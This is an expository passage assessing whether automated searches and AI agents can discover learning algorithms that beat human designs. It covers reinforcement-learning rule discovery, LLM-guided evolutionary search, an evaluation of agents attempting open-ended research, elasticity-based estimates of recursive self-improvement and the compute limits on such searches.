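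Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a population of agents in many complex environments to discover a new learning rule, which beat all existing rules on the Atari benchmark. Agents that used it learned, without being told to, to predict things such as upcoming large rewards and how varied their own future choices would be. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, the rule also worked on three benchmarks not used in its discovery, and a more varied set of environments produced an even better rule.

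This is better evidence for premise 2 than AutoML-Zero's rediscoveries, because the search found something new and its results improved with more experience. But the search was guided, and every environment came with an automatic score. A rule that works in video games may not work where rewards are rare and nobody can replay the same situation millions of times.

Researchers have since used language models to pursue this aim. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the model could change the learning rule, but the researchers fixed the network at two layers of 256 units, along with the method of updating its parameters. This allows a fair comparison between rules but prevents any discovery that needs a different kind of network. The test tasks included CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by choosing between two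 actions.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search that starts from three widely used algorithms designed by people. The search saves compute by giving most of the training to promising candidates. The evolved versions learned better and solved some tasks on which the originals failed. Similar changes appeared in separate searches, which suggests that they are useful and not accidents of one run.

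### AI systems as researchers

Research also involves choosing what to search for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tests whether AI agents, systems that work through long tasks by themselves, can take on a whole research question. The researchers gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the central questions of two papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the results.

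The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, the part of the work that had no program to score it. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach.

Agents that only do the engineering could still contribute to the feedback in Davidson's forecasting model, in which better AI helps to produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats each step in such a loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI increases research output by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in research output improves AI by 0.75 per cent. A 10 per cent improvement in AI then leads to a further 6 per cent, followed by 3.6 per cent, and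 so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. If the product of the two elasticities were above 1 instead of 0.6, each round would be larger than the last.

The paper's "back-of-the-envelope calculation" suggests that the real feedback loops are not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. The calculation is too rough to show when that would change. According to the paper, AI could also get better at AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. In that case, even strong feedback might not lead to HLMI.

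### Whether a search has replaced human designs

None of these searches has produced a general learning method that replaced the ones people designed. AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered known techniques, and AlphaEvolve improved training only by speeding up a calculation. The 2025 reinforcement-learning rule outperformed human designs, but only for one kind of learning. The RLDISCOVER search a year later still started from algorithms people had written.

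The searches that worked were guided, and all of them used a score that a program could calculate. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments because a program can't score them. A new method for training language models could be scored automatically by measuring the trained model's loss, but a reliable score would take a lot of computing power because small experiments can be misleading.

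The compute in one of today's largest training runs, about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could test a thousand methods with 4 × 10²³ FLOP each, slightly more than GPT-3's training took. If a search by random changes needed 10¹³ candidates, as AutoML-Zero's did, each would get 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, which a current chip performs in a tenth of a second. That is far too little to show how a method works at scale. A search guided by a language model could run realistic tests, but it would succeed only if a better method were among the first thousand or so that the model suggested. That depends on what the model has learned from earlier research, and faster chips would only increase the number of suggestions that could be tested.
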